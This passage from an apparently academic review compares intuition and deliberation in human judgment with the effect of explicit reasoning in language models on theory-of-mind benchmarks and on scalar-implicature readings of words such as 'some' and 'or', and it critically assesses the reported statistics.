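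The conflict with Ambady might arise because only the executives could use the extra thought to gather more evidence. Her viewers had already seen a few seconds of silent film and could learn nothing more from it. The executives thought about reasoning before they met their partner, so those in a more careful frame of mind could have noticed more during the conversation. If so, careful thought helps when it leads people to collect better evidence, and giving reasons hurts when it changes how they weigh evidence they already have. An experiment would need to vary both to confirm this. Ma-Kellams and Lerner suggest that their result may hold mainly for strangers, and that intuition may do better with friends or where a stereotype is accurate.

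### Imagining another's perspective, or asking

The largest set of experiments tested one common form of deliberation, imagining oneself in the other person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, first asked 336 people whether this would improve people's accuracy on various tests, and about two-thirds thought it would. They then ran 25 experiments to check whether it did.

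In the first 15 experiments, people judged strangers by naming emotions from photographs, telling real smiles from fake ones, or deciding whether someone in a video was lying. Some participants were told to imagine the stranger's perspective, while a control group received no special instructions. Those told to imagine it took longer and found the task harder, so they were evidently making an effort, but they scored lower in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Only three of those differences were significant on their own, and the one gain, on a test of smiles, was significant too. Overall, imagining the stranger's perspective lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.26, 95% interval from −0.40 to −0.12). This is a very small difference in practice. On the most frequently used test, which has 24 photographs of faces, people who imagined the stranger's perspective got, on average,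 less than one fewer face right.

The next nine experiments used couples, or strangers who had just talked, and most asked people to predict each other's tastes and opinions. Imagining the other person's perspective made the predictions slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and no different on two others.

Telling people to think harder or to rely on intuition did not improve their accuracy, which suggests that they had not been thinking too much. When Eyal and colleagues told people to think especially hard about the faces, they got 18.8 out of 24 right, almost the same as the control group's 18.5. In another experiment, people told to rely on intuition scored 17.8, significantly below the control group's 18.9. A similar instruction to use intuition made no significant difference when people judged smiles.

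The problem may be what people base their guesses on when they imagine someone else's view. Imagining it did make them less likely to assume that others know what they know. But replacing one's own opinion with a guess about someone else's helps only if the guess is more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of married couples, who tend to have similar beliefs. The spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that they agreed completely.

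In the last experiment, 104 couples took part, and one member of each predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about the questions, without using the scale.

| What people did first | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers they believed they had right | Confidence, 0 to 10 |
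|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Imagined the partner's day in writing | 4.0 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 | 6.7 and 7.0 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

Random guessing would get about three answers right. Asking helped a great deal, and people who asked about half of the questions improved only on those. Imagining gave no benefit. The drop from 4.9 to 4.0 correct answers could be chance, since each group had only about 20 couples. But the predictions were further from the partner's true answers on average (1.71 points on the scale, against 1.46), and that difference was statistically significant.

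Confidence was barely related to accuracy. Eyal and colleagues write that imagining the partner's perspective raised confidence, but their tests found no significant differences in confidence between the groups. It is safer to conclude that people who had just heard their partner's opinions felt little surer than people who had only imagined them. Everyone greatly overestimated how many answers they had right.

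A few minutes of conversation changed accuracy far more than any instruction about how to think. This suggests that having the right information matters more than choosing between intuition and deliberation. The experiment doesn't compare those two, though, because asking someone a question isn't a way of thinking.

### Leaving it to the unconscious

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, that people decide best if they stop thinking about the question altogether. Liu and colleagues adapted the apartment task from his experiments for language models. In the experiments, people read about apartments, cars or possible roommates, then either thought about what they had read for a few minutes or did an unrelated puzzle before choosing. Dijksterhuis argued that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, so the puzzle helps by keeping the conscious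 mind busy. In six experiments by Dijksterhuis and his collaborators that reported the effect, 62% of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim on 399 psychology students. Supporters had argued that the effect appears only under certain conditions, such as a complicated choice, so the replication met every condition the supporters' review had identified. Each student chose once among four cars and once among four apartments. The best option had nine desirable features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. The students made one choice after thinking about it and the other after a three-minute word puzzle. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzle, which is not a significant difference. The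 researchers calculated that their data were about eight times as likely if there is no effect as if the effect is as large as supporters had reported.

They also combined 61 results from published studies. Most showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The 12 were mostly small studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result were never published. The average benefit of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations before the researchers corrected for this and 0.02 afterwards, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.14. The correction relies on estimates of the missing studies, but the large replication supports it. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) also found no significant benefit from distraction in medical decisions by experts and novices.

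The students who thought about their choice did no better than those who solved puzzles, so these results don't show that deliberation is better. Students who could stop thinking whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average and did about as well as those who had to think for three minutes. Nobody in the replication had to choose immediately, so it isn't evidence against first impressions. But it does affect how we should read the experiments on language models, because Liu and colleagues counted the apartment task as a case where deliberation harms people but not models. If deliberation doesn't reliably harm people on this task, the models' results don't need a special explanation.

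### When intuition deserves trust

Some people have very good intuitions about their work, so it would help to know in advance whose to trust. *Intuition's Powers and Perils* (2010) attributes sound intuition to associations learned through experience, but warns that unchecked gut feelings mislead people. Kahneman and Klein were more exact in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying the errors that intuition causes, and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation is regular enough for cues to predict what happens and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, as the couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment demonstrated.

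Those couples also show why long experience isn't enough. They had been together for ten years on average, but they predicted only about a quarter of their partner's answers exactly. The statements came from consumer research, such as one about whether the partner would like to spend a year in London or Paris. A couple can live together for years without discussing most of these topics, so neither partner learns when an assumption about the other is wrong.

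A teacher who judges a pupil's mood is in a better position. She sees the same child nearly every day, and a child who is upset often behaves differently from usual. If she guesses that he is upset and asks him to read aloud, she may find out within a minute whether she was right. After a few months, her first impression that something is wrong is probably worth acting on, even if she can't say what she noticed. It's less reliable in the first week of term. It's also less reliable with a child who hides his feelings, because she never learns about the moods she missed.

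Feedback can also mislead the person making the judgment. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor who could seemingly tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. Similarly, a teacher who decides that a boy is sullen and speaks sharply to him may make him sullen, and will then take that as proof she was right. Asking him how he is would often be a better check than trusting the hunch or thinking it over, as long as he is willing to tell her.

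An interviewer who judges whether a stranger is honest meets neither condition. The outward signs of lying are weak, as a later section explains. The interviewer also rarely learns the truth, since rejected candidates are seldom seen again and a successful liar may never be found out. In Eyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, people watched ten short videos, half of which showed someone lying, so guessing would get five right on average. The control group got 4.9 right but thought they had got 6.4. The group that imagined the speaker's perspective got 4.8 right but thought they had got 7.0.

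More interviews wouldn't fix this, because experience without feedback mostly adds confidence. Thinking carefully about the candidate's manner won't help much either if it reveals so little. Asking directly worked well for couples, but it fails with someone who has a reason to lie. An interviewer who doubts that a candidate managed twelve people would do better to call the previous employer.

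## Tracking what other people believe

An interviewer has little evidence for judging whether a stranger is lying, but a false-belief story contains all the information needed for the answer. Written reasoning often helps with these stories, but Gong and colleagues also reported some large drops in performance, and it isn't clear that deliberation caused all of them.

### Three tests and five pairs of models

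Gong and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three tests. HiToM is the set of object-moving stories with up to four levels of belief. ToMATO consists of questions about conversations between language models playing characters. The questions are about what a speaker believed, wanted, felt, intended or knew at some point, with at most two levels. ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states with only one level. The nine models were compared in five pairs, with GPT-4o as the non-reasoning partner of both o3 and o4-mini.

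| Accuracy without → with reasoning (%) | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

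The reasoning model did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO, mostly by a few points. The differences on HiToM are larger and go both ways. Only the two Qwen rows compare the same weights with reasoning on and off. On HiToM, turning reasoning on lowered the smaller model's score by 7.7 points and raised the larger model's by 9.4.

Much of the gain on ToMBench came from questions about beliefs. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those questions from 65.6% to 83.3%, and R1 scored nine points above V3. Questions about desires showed no consistent change. On ToMATO, Qwen3-8B's losses were mostly on second-order questions. Its accuracy barely changed on first-order beliefs, but fell from 59.5% to 49.3% on second-order beliefs and from 66.0% to 51.8% on second-order intentions. So reasoning seems to have helped this model infer what one person thinks, but hurt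 it when it had to infer what one person thinks about another's mental state.

### Beliefs inside beliefs

One HiToM story starts with five people in a bathroom and a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves. Jacob leaves next. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves, then Lucas leaves, and finally Alexander puts the pepper back in the suitcase and leaves. A third-order question would be where Alexander thinks Lily thinks Sophia thinks the pepper is. The answer is the bottle, because Sophia left before the pepper was moved again and the other two watched her leave. The model picks from 15 containers, so random guessing would get about 7% right.

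| Order of belief | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (where it really is) | 97.9 | 98.8 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 37.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 36.7 | 20.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

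Reasoning helped or did no harm on questions up to the first order. From the second order on, R1 and the smaller Qwen scored well below their non-reasoning counterparts. On fourth-order questions, R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%. The larger Qwen did better with reasoning at every order, and o3 likewise outperformed GPT-4o.

V3's scores are also odd, because they hardly change between first-order and fourth-order questions. The pepper story suggests a possible reason. If everyone assumes that nothing moves after they leave, the answer to any nested question about the pepper is where it was when the first of the named people left. A model that learns this rule can answer a fourth-order question about as easily as a second-order one, without working through the nesting. HiToM's deceptive characters make some stories harder, and nobody has shown that V3 uses the rule. Still, its high score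 on fourth-order questions isn't good evidence that it tracks four levels of belief.

Gong and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two tests. They also capped the reasoning of the Qwen models. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% without the cap and 55.8% with no reasoning. The best cap varied with the model and the test. For Qwen3-32B, it was 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on ToMATO.

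At 70.6%, a limited amount of reasoning beat a direct answer from the same weights by about 15 points on the hardest of the three tests. Ordinary step-by-step prompts helped too, raising V3 from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B, with its built-in reasoning off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. The 2023 HiToM paper had found no significant gain from such prompts, but with older models. So reasoning doesn't in itself ruin performance on nested beliefs, though too much of it may.

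The two starting scores in that prompting test, 66.5% and 52.5%, are three and six points lower than the same models scored in the main comparison. A change of set-up can apparently move a score by as much as most of the ToMATO losses. Each of those losses is therefore weak evidence on its own, although all five are in the same direction.

Gong and colleagues also concluded that the two modes of Qwen3-32B have complementary strengths, because they often got different questions right. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, both modes answered the same 58 correctly, reasoning alone got another 49, and direct answering alone got another 39. They recommend a system that adjusts the amount of reasoning to each question. But two modes with these scores would both be right on about 43 questions even if their successes were unrelated. The actual overlap of 58 is only a little higher, so much of the disagreement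 could be luck.

### Stopping at the third "wait"

If the best cap differs from case to case, a model needs some other signal that it has thought enough. Gong and colleagues used the word "wait" as that signal, because reasoning models tend to write it before they recheck something or change strategy. In their Slow-to-Fast method, a program counts the waits and, when the model is about to write the third one, inserts a sentence that ends the reasoning and asks for an answer.

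The rule improved all five open models tested on HiToM, by between 0.2 and 13 points. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs gained the most, rising from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, almost exactly its score with reasoning off. On ToMATO, the rule raised Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 70.0%, close to the 70.5% it gets by answering directly. For this model, then, the rule only reversed the loss from reasoning. On ToMBench, the rule made little difference to four models and lowered the score of the fifth, a small Llama, by about three points.

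### Choosing from a list

The list of 15 containers turned out to matter as well. When Gong and colleagues removed it and let the models name the container themselves, the comparison between reasoning and direct answering reversed:

| HiToM accuracy (%) | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7 | 51.0 |

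Gong and colleagues call the problem option matching. From reading the models' reasoning, they concluded that a model given a list of answer options often stops following the story and looks for reasons why one of them might be right. Without the list, it works through the events in order. Direct answers got worse without the list, perhaps because the options had given the model useful hints.

Their second remedy, Think-to-Match, hides the options while the model reasons and shows them when it finishes or reaches the third "wait". This improved scores on HiToM but not on the other two tests. A HiToM answer is always a container from the story, so a model that reasons correctly will find its answer on the list. Questions in the other two tests are more open-ended. In the one about Xiao Hong's smile, for example, the model's answer wasn't on the list. Hiding the options therefore helps only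 when the question has one answer that the model could state unprompted.

### Did the models run out of room?

The 2,048-token output limit may explain much of the harm on HiToM. It may have cut some responses off before they reached an answer, so that they counted as wrong. Gong and colleagues don't report this, so it is an inference from their figures.

R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster around the length where that limit would fall. The distribution also fits a limit, which would make lengths bunch up just below it, whereas lengths that vary naturally tend to tail off.

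The scores on the hardest questions are also suspiciously low. The pepper story mentions only three containers, so a model that picked one at random would be right a third of the time. R1 and Qwen3-8B got about a fifth of the fourth-order questions right. If the other stories are similar, these models did worse than if they had picked randomly from the containers mentioned. This could happen if some responses gave no answer, or if the models made a consistent mistake, such as always giving the pepper's real location.

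Responses cut off at the token limit could explain nearly every HiToM result described so far. Higher-order questions need longer reasoning, so more responses would hit the limit. Raising o3's effort would also make more responses hit it, if the limit counted o3's hidden reasoning. Forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens, or at the third "wait", would get an answer from responses that were about to reach the limit, and removing the options would help by shortening the reasoning. The best cap for Qwen3-32B on HiToM, 2,000 tokens, is also just under the limit.

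Unfinished responses could plausibly explain the drop. Qwen3-8B scored 22.5 points lower in the uncapped run than in the capped run, a difference of about 270 of the 1,200 questions. It got more than 600 wrong in the uncapped run, so fewer than half of those errors would need to be unfinished responses. The model could instead have had the right answer by 1,500 tokens in hundreds of cases and then changed it to a wrong one, but that seems less likely on this scale.

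This kind of artefact is well documented in mathematics. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a small Llama model, trained on R1's outputs, on school arithmetic problems. Increasing the token limit from 256 to 512 raised accuracy by 39.7 points because more responses had room to finish. The lower score is therefore not evidence that long reasoning harms arithmetic.

The token limit explains other results less well. Responses on ToMATO clustered less at long lengths, yet every reasoning model did slightly worse there. Gong and colleagues also read failed responses and found real reasoning mistakes. In some, the model concludes that Owen believes an object is wherever it was last put, although Owen left before the last move. In others, it treats a character's claim about the object as a fact that everyone now knows. They don't report how common each type is, so we can't tell what share of the losses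 came from bad reasoning. Rerunning HiToM with a limit of, say, 16,000 tokens and counting the unfinished responses would probably answer that question.

### Familiar stories with a detail changed

A model may answer the Sally-Anne test correctly because the story appears so often in its training data. A better test changes a detail that affects the answer. For example, if Sally's basket is made of glass, she can see that the marble is gone, so she won't look for it there.

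In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested Claude on both kinds of story with its thinking on and off. It answered every question about the classic first- and second-order stories correctly either way. On 14 questions about altered stories, it earned 10 points with thinking and 7 without. In one altered story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer when asked why. On a longer test of who thinks what about whom, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

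These results favour reasoning, but a difference of three points out of 14 could easily be chance. The marks also depended partly on the quality of the explanation, which came from the reasoning in one condition and from a follow-up question in the other. Thinking didn't always help. In one scenario, a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and remarks on how clean it is. Claude got full marks with thinking off, but with thinking on it considered sarcasm and then decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess.

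Explicit reasoning didn't help in a story where Adu puts a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. Nothing hides the flower, so Adu should see where it is when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. Every model de Haan and colleagues tested failed this task. The researchers think the models failed because they can't picture the room. Claude's wording also fits a simpler explanation, which is that it mistook the story for a familiar puzzle and recited the usual solution, and careful reasoning doesn't help much after that mistake.

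Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They wrote seven false-belief scenarios, altered them in up to ten ways, and gave them to six open models from 2023 and 2024. In the reasoning condition, the model had to state what the character believed after each sentence before it gave a final answer. Averaged over the six models, this raised accuracy on the unaltered stories from 67.2% to 89.6%, but the altered stories varied a lot:

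| What the alteration does | Direct (%) | Step by step (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known trickster gives the information | 36.1 | 61.1 | +25.0 |
| Adds irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 | +11.9 |
| Asks about a different character's belief | 71.5 | 77.1 | +5.6 |
| Makes the container transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 | +4.6 |
| The character labelled or filled the container | 45.9 | 50.4 | +4.5 |
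| The character can infer from past patterns | 50.8 | 51.9 | +1.1 |
| The character can't interpret the label | 35.4 | 27.1 | −8.3 |
| Changes "in" to "on" or similar | 32.9 | 24.2 | −8.8 |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 | −12.1 |
| The character must infer from someone's feelings | 37.6 | 25.5 | −12.1 |

Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail loses its influence as the steps accumulate. If the first sentence mentions that Esther can't read the language on the label, the model has to retain that fact through several updates before using it. By then it is working from a short list of recent beliefs, and the label is the newest item. This is plausible, and it would also explain why step-by-step answers got worse on many control questions that simply asked what was really in the container. If this is the mechanism, it isn't specific to reasoning about what people believe.

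The individual losses are uncertain because the percentages imply only about 8 to 14 questions for each model and type of story, so one answer changes a score by 7 points or more. The 8.3-point loss on unreadable labels comes to four answers out of 48. Nickel and colleagues also discarded responses in the wrong format, so the two conditions may not cover quite the same questions. Llama 3 70B, which had the highest overall score both with and without reasoning, improved on six of the ten alterations and stayed level on the other four. The harm in the averages comes entirely from the five weaker models, so the averages are a poor guide to current models.

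Nickel and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer, by checking whether correct steps went with correct answers. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.58. The researchers read this as a sign that models mostly follow their own reasoning, so that a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step. But the correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a difficult story will produce both wrong steps and wrong answers even if neither causes the other.

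### Guessing what someone will say next

Stories about peppers and shoe boxes are a long way from ordinary conversation. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, used real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model reads the original post and one reply to it, then predicts what the poster will believe, feel and intend in the next message, choosing from four options each time. In a separate task, it sees two replies and picks the one that changed the poster's mind. Zamani and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on:

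| Accuracy without → with thinking (%) | Belief | Emotion | Intent | More persuasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.0 → 63.5 | 25.25 → 25.0 | 60.75 → 60.5 | 64.0 → 66.5 |
| 35B | 71.75 → 69.75 | 35.75 → 41.25 | 73.75 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 73.0 |
| 397B | 80.5 → 79.0 | 41.0 → 48.75 | 75.0 → 74.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

Thinking helped the two larger models predict emotions, while the smallest model scored at chance with or without it. Accuracy on intent questions fell with thinking at all three sizes, but only the 35B model's loss of 29 questions out of 400 is large enough to take seriously. The losses on belief questions are also small, between 6 and 10 questions.

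Zamani and colleagues suggest that emotions depend on subtle cues, which careful reading helps to bring out, while people tend to state their beliefs openly. Verbal overshadowing would lead us to expect the reverse, since feelings are supposed to be harder to put into words. But the evidence here is already in words, so there is no face or tone of voice for a description to distort. The emotion scores also call for some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer key from the poster's actual reply, and human annotators who could read that reply agreed with one another on only 70% to 75% of the emotion questions.

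ToMATO also uses conversations, and its results partly agree with these. Belief and intention scores were lower with reasoning in all five of Gong and colleagues' pairs, as they were at all three sizes of Qwen3.5. Emotion scores on ToMATO rose for o3, stayed level for Qwen3-32B and fell for the other three. Most of these differences are too small to mean much alone, and there are only eight comparisons on two tests. Still, a small loss on beliefs and intentions in conversation looks more repeatable than the large losses on HiToM, and it is harder to explain by an output limit.

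### Do these tests need reasoning at all?

A test can show the value of deliberation only if it requires deliberation. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found that simple shortcuts can solve many existing theory-of-mind tests. In *Do theory of mind benchmarks need explicit human-like reasoning in language models?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on such tests in two ways. One of these, reinforcement learning, sometimes led to what they call reasoning collapse. Gong and colleagues report that the affected models did worse than models trained by ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples. If a small model can do well without learning to reason, a high score is weak evidence that it can reason about minds, and a finding that reasoning doesn't help may only mean that the questions didn't require it.

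Tests that demand consistency seem to favour reasoning more. Kim and colleagues (2025) developed thought tracing, a method that keeps several hypotheses about what a character thinks and reweights them as the story goes on. They compared it with reasoning and non-reasoning models on four tests. De Haan and colleagues re-examined those results and found that reasoning models beat most of the others on most of the tests, though GPT-4o sometimes did as well. The gap was widest on FANToM, where a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation, so a model that is usually but not always right will score badly.

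Kim and colleagues also noticed that models tended to do worse with more reasoning effort on true-belief questions, in which the character saw the object being moved and so knows where it is. De Haan and colleagues point out that o1 doesn't seem to follow this pattern. Where the pattern holds, the error resembles the one about Adu's flower, because the model finds a false belief where there isn't one.

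De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new ability. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which is mainly about how models interpret words such as "some", cites a second paper by de Haan and colleagues from the same year in support of that view. But it also cites Lupu and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models did worse than older models on theory-of-mind versions of experiments from cognitive science.

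*Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports a more recent test on HiToM that bears directly on R1's 19.6%. It used Gemini-3 and Gemma-4, with 80 questions at each order of belief. Most methods did worse as the order increased, but one got at least 78 of the 80 questions right at every order, including the fourth. That method has the model build each character's view of the story in turn, one inside another. Models can therefore work out deeply nested beliefs in explicit steps, provided the steps follow what each character saw. R1 had to find those steps itself, with 15 containers to choose from and possibly only 2,048 tokens.

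## Working out what a speaker means

A teacher who has marked every exam says that some students passed, and a colleague concludes that not all of them did. The teacher didn't say that, but she could have said "all", which is just as short and tells people more. She would know if everyone had passed, and a helpful speaker who knew that would have used the stronger word. Linguists call the colleague's conclusion a scalar implicature, an inference from the use of a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. "Or" works the same way. Someone who says that Cheryl or Tony is coming to dinner usually suggests that they aren't both coming.

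The literal meaning of "some" allows for "all". A teacher who says "some students passed" can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself, which she couldn't do after "only some students passed". If everyone passed, her first sentence was misleading but true. It therefore has two permissible readings, a literal one (some students passed, and possibly all did) and a pragmatic one (some passed, but not all).

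The philosopher Paul Grice separated inferences like this one, which a word carries unless the context blocks them, from inferences that exist only in a particular context. If a detective asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the suspect answers "I wore gloves", the suspect means no. The same answer would mean something else in a conversation about the cold. To understand it, the detective has to know that gloves prevent fingerprints and see why the suspect mentions them. Thinking before answering affects the two kinds of inference very differently in language models.

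### How people read "some"

Psychologists have used the word "some" to test two theories of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. According to the default theory, associated with the linguist Stephen Levinson, people infer "not all" automatically and do extra work only to cancel that inference. According to relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed, people can stop at the literal meaning and infer more only if the effort seems worthwhile. If relevance theory is right, people who are rushed or distracted should infer "not all" less often.

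Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested how people interpret sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". All elephants are mammals, so the sentence is true on the literal reading but false on the pragmatic one, where "some" means "some but not all". A person's answer therefore shows which reading they chose. People who answered "false" took longer than people who answered "true", and people chose the pragmatic reading more often when Bott and Noveck gave them more time to respond.

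De Neys and Schaeken (2007), in *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, burdened people's memory instead. 56 students saw a pattern of dots for less than a second, judged a sentence, and then had to reproduce the pattern. They rejected an average of 7.89 out of ten sentences like "Some oaks are trees" when the patterns were easy, and 7.32 when they were hard. The difference is small, and the students usually drew the inference even with hard patterns. But they judged plainly true or false sentences, such as "Some tigers are fish", equally well in both conditions, so the load hadn't simply confused them.

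An answer can be slow even when the inference behind it is quick. Someone who reads the sentence as "some but not all elephants are mammals" may go looking for an elephant that isn't a mammal, and that search takes time however quickly the reading came to mind. Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, therefore had people answer at a signal given after varying delays, and measured how accuracy grew with time. People were still slower to reach the "not all" reading from "some" than from "only some", which states the same meaning outright, so the complexity of the meaning couldn't explain the delay. Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures*, found that a memory load made people less likely to draw the inference from "some" but didn't affect how they interpreted "only some". Both results suggest that the effort comes from inferring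 what the words leave unstated.

Other researchers dispute that the inference is slow. In an earlier experiment by Huang and Snedeker, people's eyes were slow to settle on the right picture after they heard "some". Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010), in *"Some", And Possibly All, Scalar Inferences Are Not Delayed*, attributed the delay to the experiment's other sentences, which used exact numbers and so made "some" an odd choice. The delay disappeared without the numbers. Huang and Snedeker (2018), in *Some inferences still take time*, maintain that a delay occurs in some circumstances. *'But' Implicatures* reviews another study, which found that people with more working memory were more likely to choose the literal reading, perhaps because suppressing the pragmatic one takes effort. *Scales and scalarity* questions whether results for "some" hold for other words of this kind, such as "might"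 or "scarce".

Age has a clearer effect than working memory. Janssens, Fabry and Schaeken (2014), in *'Some' Effects of Age, Task, Task Content and Working Memory*, found that three-year-olds often read "some" literally, while five- and seven-year-olds were good at the pragmatic reading. Among the older children, those with more working memory did not draw the inference significantly more often. On balance, a little more time or attention seems to make adults slightly more pragmatic when they judge sentences, but psychologists don't agree on why.

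### Models that think longer read "some" more literally

If the pragmatic reading takes effort, a model that thinks for longer should choose it more often. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues tested this on 40 open reasoning models and several closed ones. In a typical question, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all teenagers criticize Guy. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" the literal one. The researchers kept the weights fixed and switched thinking off, stopped it after a set number of tokens, or let it run to its natural end. The safety limit was 8,192 tokens, four times the limit that may have distorted the belief tests of Gong and colleagues.

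Thinking made interpretations of "some", "or" or both significantly more literal in 30 of the 40 open models. Five showed no significant change, four became less literal, and one changed only when the question had a yes-or-no answer. The table gives the change in percentage points for some of the open and closed models. Brackets mark changes that could be due to chance. For gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5, the table compares the lowest effort setting with the highest.

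| Model | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" | Accuracy on indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | (+6.5) |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | (+2.5) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −39.1 | −23.2 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | (−16.7) | −22.2 | +10.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | (+3.2) |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | (+6.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | (+4.4) | (+5.0) |
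| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | (+10.6) | (+2.5) |

To see when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut off a model's completed reasoning at successive points and forced an answer at each one. Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic answer, "not all", 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens, and only 1.1% by the end. In two-thirds of its responses, the model gave the pragmatic answer at one or more of the cuts and the literal answer at the end. That share is probably too high, since a response needed only one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts, and some of those answers will have occurred by chance.

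The late fall is more general than the early rise, since Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning became more literal without first becoming more pragmatic. The cause of the fall is also unclear. Kou and colleagues had predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the switch, but these words did so in only about a fifth of the Qwen3-8B responses that switched.

### Is it only a habit of answering "no"?

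Thinking could make a model look more literal only because it makes the model more likely to answer "no". Kou and colleagues checked this by rewording the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer. Qwen3-8B then became 22.7 points more pragmatic with thinking, which is what a shift towards "no" would produce. They also tried a version with three options, in which thinking reduced the model's pragmatic answers for "some" by 34 points. But the question in that version is whether the second sentence follows if the first is true, and the literal answer is correct. The size of the effect in Qwen3-8B, the model with the most striking figures, is therefore uncertain.

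The evidence from two other models is stronger. Qwen3.5-9B became more literal by over 30 points however the researchers worded the question. When they removed the speaker's sentence, GPT-5 became more likely to answer "yes" at higher reasoning effort, so a general drift toward "yes" would have hidden its literal shift rather than caused it.

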